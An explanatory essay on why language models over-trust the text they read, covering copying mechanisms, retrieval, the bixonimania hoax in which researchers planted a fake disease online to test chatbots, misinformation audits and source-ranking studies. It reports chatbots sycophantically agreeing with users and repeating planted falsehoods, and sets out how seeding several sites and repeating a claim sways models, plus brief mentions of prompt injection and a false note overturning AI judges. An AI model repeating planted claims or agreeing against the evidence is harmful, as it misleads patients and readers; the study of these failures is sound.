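# Why language models over-trust what they read, and how errors spread through automated pipelines

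## Why a language model tends to believe the text it is given

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on one. People use these models to summarise reports, draft letters, write up medical consultations and answer questions from web pages. In nearly all of this work, the model bases its output on text that came from somewhere else. A model's *context* is the text it has available when it answers, as opposed to what it learned in training. *Source text* is any document, web page, transcript or message that a model reads to produce its output.

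Language models rely heavily on the text they are given, even when it is wrong. Saying that a model "believes" a document is shorthand for saying that its output treats the document as true. This matters more as offices automate their paperwork, because a growing share of source text now comes from other models. A *pipeline* is a chain of automated steps in which each step's output becomes the next step's input. For example, one program transcribes a consultation, a model turns the transcript into a note, and another model turns the note into a referral letter. A mistake in the transcript can reach the letter before anyone has read the transcript or the letter.

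### How source text reaches the model

Sometimes a user pastes a document in. Other times, the software around the model fetches documents, often from the web, and adds them to the context before the model answers. This is called *retrieval*. Markowitz and Levine (2026) describe one such system in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*. To help models judge whether statements were lies, they collected 50 works from the academic literature on lying and cut them into 5,808 passages. For each statement, one search ranked the passages by shared words and another ranked them by closeness of meaning. The software merged the two rankings and placed the top six passages ahead of the question.

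Neither ranking measures whether a passage is true. The researchers had also removed tables and reference lists, since those match poorly in a search by meaning or add little theory. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it discards part of each passage's *provenance*, the record of where a statement came from and what happened to it since. Models do react to provenance labels, although a label is only text that anyone can write. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models acting as graders favoured answers labelled "human" over those labelled "AI", and both over answers of unknown origin.

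### Prediction, then copying

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's *weights* (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The error at each position, the *loss*, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

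*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows why training a model to predict the next token leads it to rely on context. If *h*(*n*) is the uncertainty that remains about token *n* once all the tokens before it are known, no model can have an average loss at that position below *h*(*n*). For text whose statistics stay stable throughout, *h*(*n*+1) ≤ *h*(*n*), so on average further reading never makes the next token harder to predict. A model that has reached the minimum loss must therefore have learned to use what it has read. The paper's toy example has two bodies of text that never mix, one about Harry Potter and one about Willy Wonka. Once one of the names has appeared, it is the model's best clue to which name comes next.

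Training a model to predict text rewards agreement with the rest of the document. If a letter mentions a penicillin allergy on its first page, it will very probably mention penicillin again on its third, whether or not the patient has the allergy. Knowing what is true helps the model predict text only to the extent that documents tend to be true.

Copying is among the first things a model learns from this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced it to pairs of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", one head tags each token with the token before it. The other, the *induction head*, uses those tags to find what followed "cat" last time, and raises the probability of "sat". In small models, disabling these heads sharply reduced the benefit of context.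 For large models, the evidence that they account for most of this benefit was correlational.

Induction heads form early in training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they appear between 64 million and 3 billion training tokens. The amount of text per training step predicts when they form well, and model size makes no significant difference. The researchers also found that the heads depend on word pairs recurring often and reliably in the training text, which means that copying develops because documents are consistent with themselves.

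Induction heads are only part of the explanation. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports them in all eight small open models it examined, but disabling the other main component in the same layer did comparable or greater damage than disabling the heads. Models can also copy meaning without copying the exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads that copy whole units of meaning, and when they disabled the word-by-word heads, the models paraphrased instead. A false claim can therefore pass from a document into a summary in new wording, which makes it look less like a copy.

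Training also stores facts in the model's weights, and these can conflict with the context. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the false sentence, the figures fell to about 85%.

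The test behind the 99% figure cannot separate belief in a document from deference to a person, because the false sentence was in the user's own message with no source named. The sentence also came directly before the question, so the models may have taken it as material for the answer. In a further test, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, and they followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Some of their apparent credulity therefore came from guessing that they were supposed to answer from the text they were given.

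### What later training adds

After the prediction stage, developers train the model to follow instructions, rewarding the answers that graders prefer. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI says it aims for models that are useful, safe and suited to the needs of users and developers. A user who asks for a summary of a contract, for example, generally needs to know what it says.

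Some training directly rewards closeness to the supplied text. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward a model for greater confidence in an answer when the supporting document is present. The grader in *LongRM* (2025) scores answers from 0 to 10 on how well clues from a document support them, "without referencing any external information or your own knowledge". If the context does not contain enough to answer the question, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) gives the model +1 for "I don't know" and −1 for any answer, so a correct answer from memory is penalized as much as a wrong one. None of the three rewards a model for noticing that the document is mistaken, though these are research methods and commercial training may differ.

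Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained small and mid-sized models on exam questions in health, law, economics and psychology, each with eight documents attached. They varied how many of the eight came from the right field. More relevant documents in training made the models more accurate when the test documents supported the right answer, and less accurate when the documents misled or were missing. The researchers call this "context addiction". When the answer is in the context, storing it in the weights does less to reduce the training loss.

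Later training can also make models less trusting. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three small models before and after instruction training, using false facts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". The models followed a bare false sentence 65% to 87% of the time before the training, and only 22% to 37% afterwards. But when the researchers put the same falsehood in a short, coherent passage about Messi's career in the NBA, the trained models followed it 88% to 99% of the time. Jeripity Venkata, by contrast, found that much larger models almost always followed even single false sentences. How well known the facts were does not explain the difference, since four of his five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time even on the best-known third of the questions. The two studies used different prompts and different models,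 and either could be responsible. The result for coherent passages is more worrying in practice, because most real documents consist of them.

### One stream of text

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched documents as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has to learn what they mean. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues note in *ASIDE* (2025) that earlier researchers blamed the lack of any built-in separation between instructions and data for *prompt injection*, in which commands planted in text such as a web page hijack a model.

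Companies respond by training models to rank their instructions. OpenAI calls its ranking the Chain of Command. The 2024 version, quoted and discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, put the platform's rules first, then the developer's, then the user's, then the output of tools such as web search. Models should treat commands inside an attachment or a search result as information with no authority. This ranking covers which instructions a model should follow, but not which factual claims it should accept. A web page can still supply claims, and the model's input has no built-in marker that separates sound claims from doubtful ones.

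In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) used models with tools to judge whether other AI systems had completed their tasks, and inserted one false note, attributed to an authority and backed by no evidence. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, even though the judges had gathered decisive evidence themselves.

### Grounding and factual accuracy

Suppose a patient reacts badly to codeine, but a clerk picks the wrong line on a form, and her hospital letter lists an allergy to penicillin that she doesn't have. A model summarises the letter for her family doctor and writes "Allergic to penicillin". The sentence has *grounding*, because its source text supports it, but it lacks *factual accuracy*, because it is false. If the model had written "Allergic to codeine" with nothing in the letter to support it, the sentence would have been accurate but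 ungrounded.

Models often add correct information that the source text doesn't support. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites work on summaries in which more than half of the unsupported names and other entities that models added were correct.

Researchers have not always distinguished the two properties. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for consistency with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge, but notes that other researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which removes the distinction. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labels summary sentences as supported by the document, contradicting it, or fabricated by the model. It starts from the assumption that the document and the world never disagree, which makes the labels cleaner but excludes the penicillin letter.

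Checks on generated text mostly measure grounding, because this only requires comparing the text with its source. Checking accuracy requires information from the patient, or at least another record. A perfect grounding check would pass the penicillin summary, and making the model more faithful to its source would only make it more likely to repeat the error.

### Three failures that look alike

A wrong allergy in a summary can have three causes. The model may have invented it without any basis in the letter, or accurately repeated an error in the letter. Or the letter may have been right, but the model agreed when the doctor typed "she's allergic to penicillin, isn't she?" This third cause is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from default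 credulity and attributes sycophancy to training that rewarded agreement with a user's stated preferences.

These problems also require different checks. Comparing the summary with the letter reveals details the model invented, but not errors it copied from the letter, which only independent evidence can reveal. The natural test for sycophancy is to ask the question again without the doctor's opinion.

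### Truth bias in models and people

*Truth bias* is the tendency to judge statements honest whether or not they are. Psychologists measure it as the share of statements that a judge calls true. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2023) reports nearly 1,000 such judgments. People called 59% to 64% of statements true, while the models of the time called 67% to 99% true, depending on the model and the prompt.

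Later models vary widely in how often they accept text as true. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models judge hotel reviews, half of them fake. Models that work through intermediate steps before answering called 59% of the reviews true on average, against 71% for the others. But individual models ranged from 45% to 91%, and one of the step-by-step models called 79% true. Barkett and colleagues describe the models that did well on honest reviews and badly on fake ones as sycophantic. That seems to be the wrong word, because the prompts contained no opinion for the models to agree with, and any judge that calls nearly everything true will show the same pattern.

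The bias can also reverse. In *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged 71.7% of statements about friends to be true, but judged that more than three-quarters of the people questioned about cheating were lying. In the newest of these tests, Markowitz and Levine collected 39,200 judgments from four models, and 58.3% of them were "true", about the same share as for humans. But every prompt named a theory of deception, and changing only the theory moved that share from 32% to 88% while accuracy stayed close to chance. Given these results, the 2023 comparison no longer describes models in general.

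All of these tests asked the model outright whether somebody was lying, but a request to summarise a letter does not suggest that anyone might be. Markowitz and Hancock found that GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception unless the prompt did, which may be their more useful result for work with documents.

### Why trust is a sensible default

Most documents are mostly right. Truth-default theory, Levine's account of why people generally believe one another, starts from the premise that most information is accurate enough to act on (*Automated Trust*, 2026). In an interview with Higley (*Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, 2025), Markowitz adds that constant doubt would take a great deal of effort and strain relationships.

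When most of a text is true, a model that rejects whatever it judges false can throw out far more true statements than false ones. Suppose a patient's file has 1,000 statements, 20 of them wrong, and the model can tell true from false 54.6% of the time, the overall accuracy in Markowitz and Levine's experiment. It would catch about 11 of the errors and reject about 445 correct statements. A model with medical knowledge should do better on a medical file than on strangers' lies, but it would still have to wrongly reject no more than about 2% of the true statements to avoid rejecting more true statements than false ones. This problem appeared in the Gemini experiments, where the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the mix of liars and honest people matched ordinary life.

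What a model learned in training is a poor substitute for the file, because it doesn't include last Tuesday's letter or the patient's blood results. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that blindly following the context and trusting only what the model learned in training can both do harm. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) treats excessive doubt as a separate failure, which it calls "ambiguity paralysis". To place its trust better, a model needs some reason to doubt one statement and accept another, such as a contradiction elsewhere in the file, a dose outside the usual range, or a source with a poor record. A retrieval system that strips out provenance removes some of these reasons.

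## An invented disease that chatbots described as real

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania. The team published a handful of documents about it online to test whether chatbots would present it as medical fact, and within weeks several did. The papers among these documents were full of jokes and open admissions that the work was made up, so readers had far more reason to doubt them than they would have with most false documents.

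### Planting the disease

Osmanovic Thunström teaches medicine and psychology students, and she noticed that few of them knew where a language model's training text comes from. She explains her design in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She started with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that developers use for training. She expected a university and a named researcher to look credible to anyone who did not look closely, and she spread mentions over several sites so the disease would seem to have more than one source.

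The name first appeared in March 2024, in two posts the team published on the blogging site Medium. Two *preprints*, research papers that go online before peer review, followed on Preprints.org. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) went up on 26 April and describes software that detects the disease from images of eyelids with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024) went up on 6 May and describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light raised the pigmentation around people's eyes by 15%.

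Both preprints list Lazljiv Izgubljenovic as lead author, a name that translates roughly as "lying loser", and both credit their funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The software preprint also thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. Its results section includes the words "this entire paper is made up". Even the disease's name was a clue, since doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

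The trial preprint is less explicit. It calls its participants "made-up" three times and has an "r-BS design" in its title, but it never states outright that the disease is invented. Neither preprint has a plain warning in its abstract, the summary that most readers see first. An expert could still have spotted errors in both abstracts. Both give blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. The trial's abstract also mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, whose types run from I to VI.

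### What the chatbots answered

Chris Stokel-Walker described the experiment in a *Nature* feature in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats his examples. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms fitted it. Some of these answers were replies to direct questions about bixonimania, and others were replies to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

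Replies to direct questions are weaker evidence than replies in which the model was first to name the disease. A question that names a disease implies that it exists, and a model may go along with that, as models did with the false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's prompts. When the user never typed the name, the model must have got it from the planted documents or from something that repeated them.

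Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that in those conversations a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies. It would suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. A real patient with sore eyes would therefore have been given several sensible explanations first. The published answers are also only examples, so they show that chatbots could repeat the invention, but not how often they did.

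### Into a medical journal

Some researchers repeated it too. In November 2024, the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra of 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes at a hospital in northern India. Its discussion section includes the sentence "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". POM stands for periorbital melanosis, the medical term for dark circles.

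Banchhor and colleagues cited the trial preprint, not the other preprint, which announced its own fabrication, so it is slightly unfair to say, as people often do, that scientists cited a paper that admitted it was made up. Still, anyone who read the trial preprint through would have come across the made-up participants and Sideshow Bob. The claim also became firmer when it was repeated. Further research into the mechanism "is warranted" in the preprint but "is underway" in the journal article.

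The article's measurements do not depend on the invented disease. The researchers found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for those with mild ones, and bixonimania was a convenient explanation for the difference. Osmanovic Thunström links such citations to academics' growing reliance on AI tools and points to the rising number of fake references in papers, though AI tools may or may not have led to the citation in this article.

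She also believes that the citation led chatbots to treat the disease as better established. This is plausible, because the journal article repeats the claim without the jokes. A model that retrieves it also retrieves the names of three dermatologists, the name of a peer-reviewed journal and an ordinary reference. But she does not compare chatbot answers from before and after November 2024, so the size of the effect is unknown.

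*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and Stokel-Walker's feature appeared on 7 April. Three days later Preprints.org withdrew the trial preprint, which had been online for almost two years. The notice that replaced it, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". After the hoax was exposed, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. This is weak evidence that they had become better at judging sources, since a web search for the disease's name now leads to accounts of the hoax.

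### Training data or live search

Documents about the disease could have entered a model's training data and changed its weights, or the software around the model could have fetched them from the web while the model was answering.

The chatbots' answers in April 2024 very likely came from live search, because developers collect training text months before they release a model and the name bixonimania was only weeks old. The software preprint went up on 26 April, and the trial preprint did not exist until May. Unless the quoted answers date from the last few days of April, the chatbots had only the Medium posts to draw on, so Sideshow Bob and the admission that the paper was made up had little or no part in the answers, contrary to a popular reading of the experiment.

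The evidence that models learned about the disease in training is much weaker. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl and says that both the blogs and the preprints "were picked up", but she also notes that the chatbots were taking in live information from the internet. Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT was still suggesting the disease in 2025, by which time it could have come from either training data or web search. A clean test would be to describe the symptoms, without naming the disease, to a model whose training text runs past May 2024 and whose web search is switched off.

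A withdrawn web page disappears from live search fairly soon, but a claim stored in a model's weights stays there until the developer trains the model again. Warnings also work differently in live search than in training.

### Why a warning may not help

A retrieval system often gives the model pieces of a document instead of the whole. The software preprint's introduction calls bixonimania "a rare hyperpigmentation disorder", and the admission that the disease is invented comes several sections later. If the model receives only a passage from the introduction or the abstract, the admission can't affect its answer, because neither section contains a warning.

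If the whole preprint is in the context, the model can connect the claim with the admission while it writes its answer, though it may still give the admission too little weight.

Training offers no such moment. In 2026 researchers found that models trained on documents in which the claims were labelled false could still treat those claims as true, a failure called *negation neglect*. The training loss suggests a reason, because it depends only on the probability the model assigns to each word. If training raises the probability of "rare" after the words "Bixonimania, a" from 0.001 to 0.5, the loss at that word (−log *p*, with natural logarithms) falls from 6.9 to 0.7, whether or not the disease exists.

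The model also learns to predict the words "this entire paper is made up" where they appear in the document, after a boast about accuracy. The training loss doesn't require it to apply that admission to every other sentence. When a user later asks what bixonimania is, the preprint is no longer in the context, and the continuation the model has practised most describes a rare disorder.

The problem is worse because the software preprint uses the disease's name more than thirty times but contains only six admissions that something was invented. One of these is in the first sentence of the conclusion, which begins "Bixonimania, a rare hyperpigmentation disorder" and later mentions "its fictional nature". Training on that sentence further trains the model to predict the false description before the warning appears.

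If this account is right, a denial inside the claim should work better than a label on the document. In "Bixonimania is not a disease", the words after the name are the correction, so a model that learns to predict them learns the truth. Reading a warning is a different task because the model only has to use what is on the page. A model could therefore pass a test of reading warnings and still learn the falsehood if it were trained on the same pages.

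### A kinder result from 2026

The bixonimania experiment mostly tested chatbots that are now two years old. A test from July 2026 better reflects current products, and its results are more favourable. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?"

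They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR also ran the questions through four search engines and collected the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their results. An answer counted as a debunk only if it rejected the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing, and reached the right conclusion.

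The chatbots met that standard about three-quarters of the time. In one case, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot and Google's summary pointed out that the premise was false.

The AI summaries did worse, though they still debunked the falsehoods more often than not. Google's did so most of the time, Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its poor result rests on fewer than 15 summaries. Microsoft replied that its AI answers were grounded in search results. That answers the charge of making things up, but it doesn't help when the search results are false.

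NPR also found that the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search links, while the summaries failed more often. The comparison counted only total failures, which made it lenient toward the search links. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood.

But the comparison also left out the chatbots' muddled answers, some of which were misleading. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine never ran it; pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. The answer did include a note that no government had confirmed the figure, but not until the sixth paragraph, so someone who read only the opening would be misinformed.

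Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures included useful context and links. The first point is fair, since the questions were chosen to be difficult and the failure rate doesn't measure performance in everyday use. The second is weaker, because it relies on readers following the links.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that in NewsGuard's earlier audits, the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims had doubled in a year, as companies gave them web access and made them decline fewer questions. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the rate rose from 18% to 35% of prompts, while refusals fell from 31% to none. Part of the rise therefore came from chatbots no longer refusing prompts. Among the prompts they did answer, the share with false claims still rose, from about 26%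 to 35%.

The 2026 result may not extend to other products either. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) describes an August NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time.

### Full Fact's harsher findings

Chatbots did worse in a trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. From February 2026, reporters put a neutral question about a claim to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real, and Grok and ChatGPT wrongly located a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv.

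Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its 39 errors can't be converted to a rate and compared with NPR's three-quarters. The material also differed. Of the 33 entries in Full Fact's list of errors from before publication, 27 concern a picture or a video. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. If a model could not see the picture, it had to rely on the surrounding text, which was often the false caption. Some of these errors are therefore failures to identify an image, and are weak evidence of how far a model trusts what it reads.

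Google complained that the trial used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel for developers. Two of the three models were from an older generation, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors too. Google also said that its own retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. But it ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's corrections were already online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered on the day each claim began to spread.

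### The pages that chatbots cite

A chatbot that searches the web depends on the pages it finds, and some products choose more credible pages than others. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims from five topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity, a search-based assistant, cited the most credible sources. GPT-4o, by then an old model, cited non-credible sources more often on sensitive topics.

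In its own test, NPR found that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results did. Claude's answers contained more state-aligned sources when they failed to debunk a falsehood than when they succeeded. The bad sources may have misled the model. Or some stories may have had little other coverage, which would lead to both the bad citations and the wrong answers.

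One of the falsehoods, about a petition to remove Taiwan's president, shows how much can depend on this choice. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of the population had. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites.

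In a broader study, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, though a single weakness in any of the three was enough to fail. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

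An answer can cite a good page that doesn't support it. According to NPR, a paper from Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

### Whether anyone has rebutted the claim

The contrast between bixonimania and the monastery suggests that chatbots reject a falsehood more easily once someone has written a rebuttal. NewsGuard had prepared a fact check on every story in the NPR test, which made scoring possible but limited the test to falsehoods that a professional monitor had noticed. Nobody had a reason to write an article denying that bixonimania existed, so for two years a search for the name turned up mostly the hoax.

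Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. He and others have also found that fact checks may greatly improve models' answers once the fact checks are in the training data. In *Study*, a University of Arizona news release, Kelley describes tests of seven older models, all of which were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics.

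Full Fact's trial comes closest to a direct test, because Full Fact asked models the same question before and after a rebuttal appeared. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture was right afterwards. Grok corrected its answer about a fake picture of burning ambulances, and one Gemini model did the same for a false story that Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both corrected answers referred to Full Fact's articles. These references are good evidence that the models were using the rebuttals, since chance or the passage of time would not produce them.

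The effect was not reliable, however. Two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission after the fact check went online. Grok stopped repeating a made-up quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Before a rebuttal exists, a model has to assess a claim by how much support it has. ChatGPT did this with the Taiwanese petition when it traced the numbers to their origin. The same approach would have worked on bixonimania in April 2024, because a real eyelid disease would appear in textbooks and hospital guidance, and this one had only two posts on a blogging site. A useful answer would have told the user this and suggested conjunctivitis and allergies as possible causes instead. The approach helps less with breaking news, because even a real fire may have no reliable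 reports in its first hours.

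## Which sources models believe

In April 2024, several chatbots repeated claims about bixonimania when almost the only sources for it were two blog posts. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026), Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested whether the kind of document affects how often models accept false claims. They gave 20 models false medical advice in more than 3.4 million prompts. The models accepted it 46.1% of the time when it appeared in a hospital discharge note and 8.9% of the time when it appeared in a Reddit post.

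Models may well trust sources that look authoritative, but this comparison can't establish it, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) and other news reports nevertheless treated the comparison as evidence that models do.

### Invented advice and old rumours

According to the trade-press account *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians invented a false recommendation for each discharge note and placed it among the real ones. One false recommendation was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, and another was to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The 140 social media posts instead contained rumours already circulating, such as claims about rectal garlic and claims that some foods work as well as prescription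 blood thinners.

A model has probably met rebuttals of the garlic rumour in its training text. Nobody had a reason to rebut the laxative advice, just as nobody had a reason to deny that bixonimania existed. The comparison between 46.1% and 8.9% therefore doesn't separate the effect of the text's style from the effect of how familiar the falsehood was. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* wrongly describes the "same misinformation" as doing better in discharge notes. In HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, says that the truth of a claim matters less than "how it is written", which is more than this comparison can show.

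A third set of prompts counts somewhat against Klang's view. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers also used 300 short clinical scenarios that were meant to be realistic, yet the models rarely accepted the false advice in them. If clinical subject matter were enough to make models accept a claim, they should have accepted more of this advice. A discharge note also surrounds the false line with genuine recommendations, which may make it harder to find. A cleaner test would put the laxative advice in a Reddit post and the garlic rumour in a discharge note.

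The 46.1% is also worrying because the models missed the false advice even though the basic prompt asked them to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. A model asked only to summarise a note may be less likely to check for it.

Omar and colleagues then repeated each prompt with ten kinds of bad argument. An appeal to popularity, for example, is the claim that everyone agrees with the advice, and an appeal to authority is the claim that an expert does. With no such argument, the models accepted nearly a third of the false claims across all three sets. An appeal to popularity cut this to about one in eight, and most of the other arguments also lowered acceptance or made no clear difference. Acceptance rose overall only with appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments (claims that one small step will lead to disaster).

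The most likely explanation is that models learn to associate bad arguments with false claims. Health rumours often come with the claim that everybody knows they work, while sound medical advice rarely does, and a model trained on both can learn the difference. But a senior doctor's endorsement is normal in real medicine and usually a good reason to believe something, and warnings about what will happen if a patient skips a treatment are also normal. The results for each type of text fit this explanation. Appeals to authority raised acceptance in the discharge notes and the scenarios but made no real difference in the social media posts, where anyone can claim to have a doctor's support.

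The overall rates are a poor guide to current products because all 20 models are now old and many were small. They included versions of ChatGPT, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral, according to *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media*, and all came out before the study went online in February 2026. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights) accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%.

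### Changing only the name of the source

To isolate the effect of a source, an experimenter has to keep the claim the same and change only the name attached to it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this with 13 open models. They gave each model two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. They measured the probability of each answer with no sources named, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probabilities changed. Because the subjects and sources were invented, the models could not rely on facts or source reputations learned in training.

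The models gave the most weight to government agencies, then to newspapers, and the least to private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. The models also favoured named sources over unnamed ones, and preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

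This ranking is reasonable when nothing else is known, since a civil registry is usually a better authority on someone's date of birth than a stranger online. It fails when an individual knows more than an institution. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the two tables most of the time, even when no sources were named and they had no basis for choosing. Naming the sources barely changed how often most of them abstained.

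Models rank real newspapers in a similar way. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed screenshots of news articles to models that can read images, and changed only the newspaper's name. The model they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rated *The New York Times* highest of eight outlets and the *National Enquirer* lowest. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, though the model overrated the *Daily Mail*.

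Liao and Cao also found that the newspaper's name outweighed warning signs in the article itself. This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it seems, because they asked the model whether it was looking at a credible "news source". A careful human reader might also rely on the name, since one badly sourced article doesn't make *The New York Times* unreliable. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have been a better test.

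### Two copies of one claim

Repetition can overturn models' ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues tested a government agency, the type of source the models favored most, against social media accounts. When two accounts each supplied an identical table, all 13 models favored the accounts, and the average preference moved toward them by 34 percentage points. When the researchers listed both accounts above a single table, the preference moved by only 6 points and the models still favored the government agency. When they showed one account's table twice, without adding a new source, the preference moved by 30 points and the models again favored social media.

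The models responded to the amount of text rather than the number of independent sources. A second account that has checked the fact independently adds evidence, even if it repeats the first account's table, but a second copy of the table from the same account adds none. The researchers compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. Telling the models that repetition alone should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

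This weakness matters for retrieval because a web search often returns several pages copied from one original. Osmanovic Thunström relied on a similar effect when she spread bixonimania over several sites.

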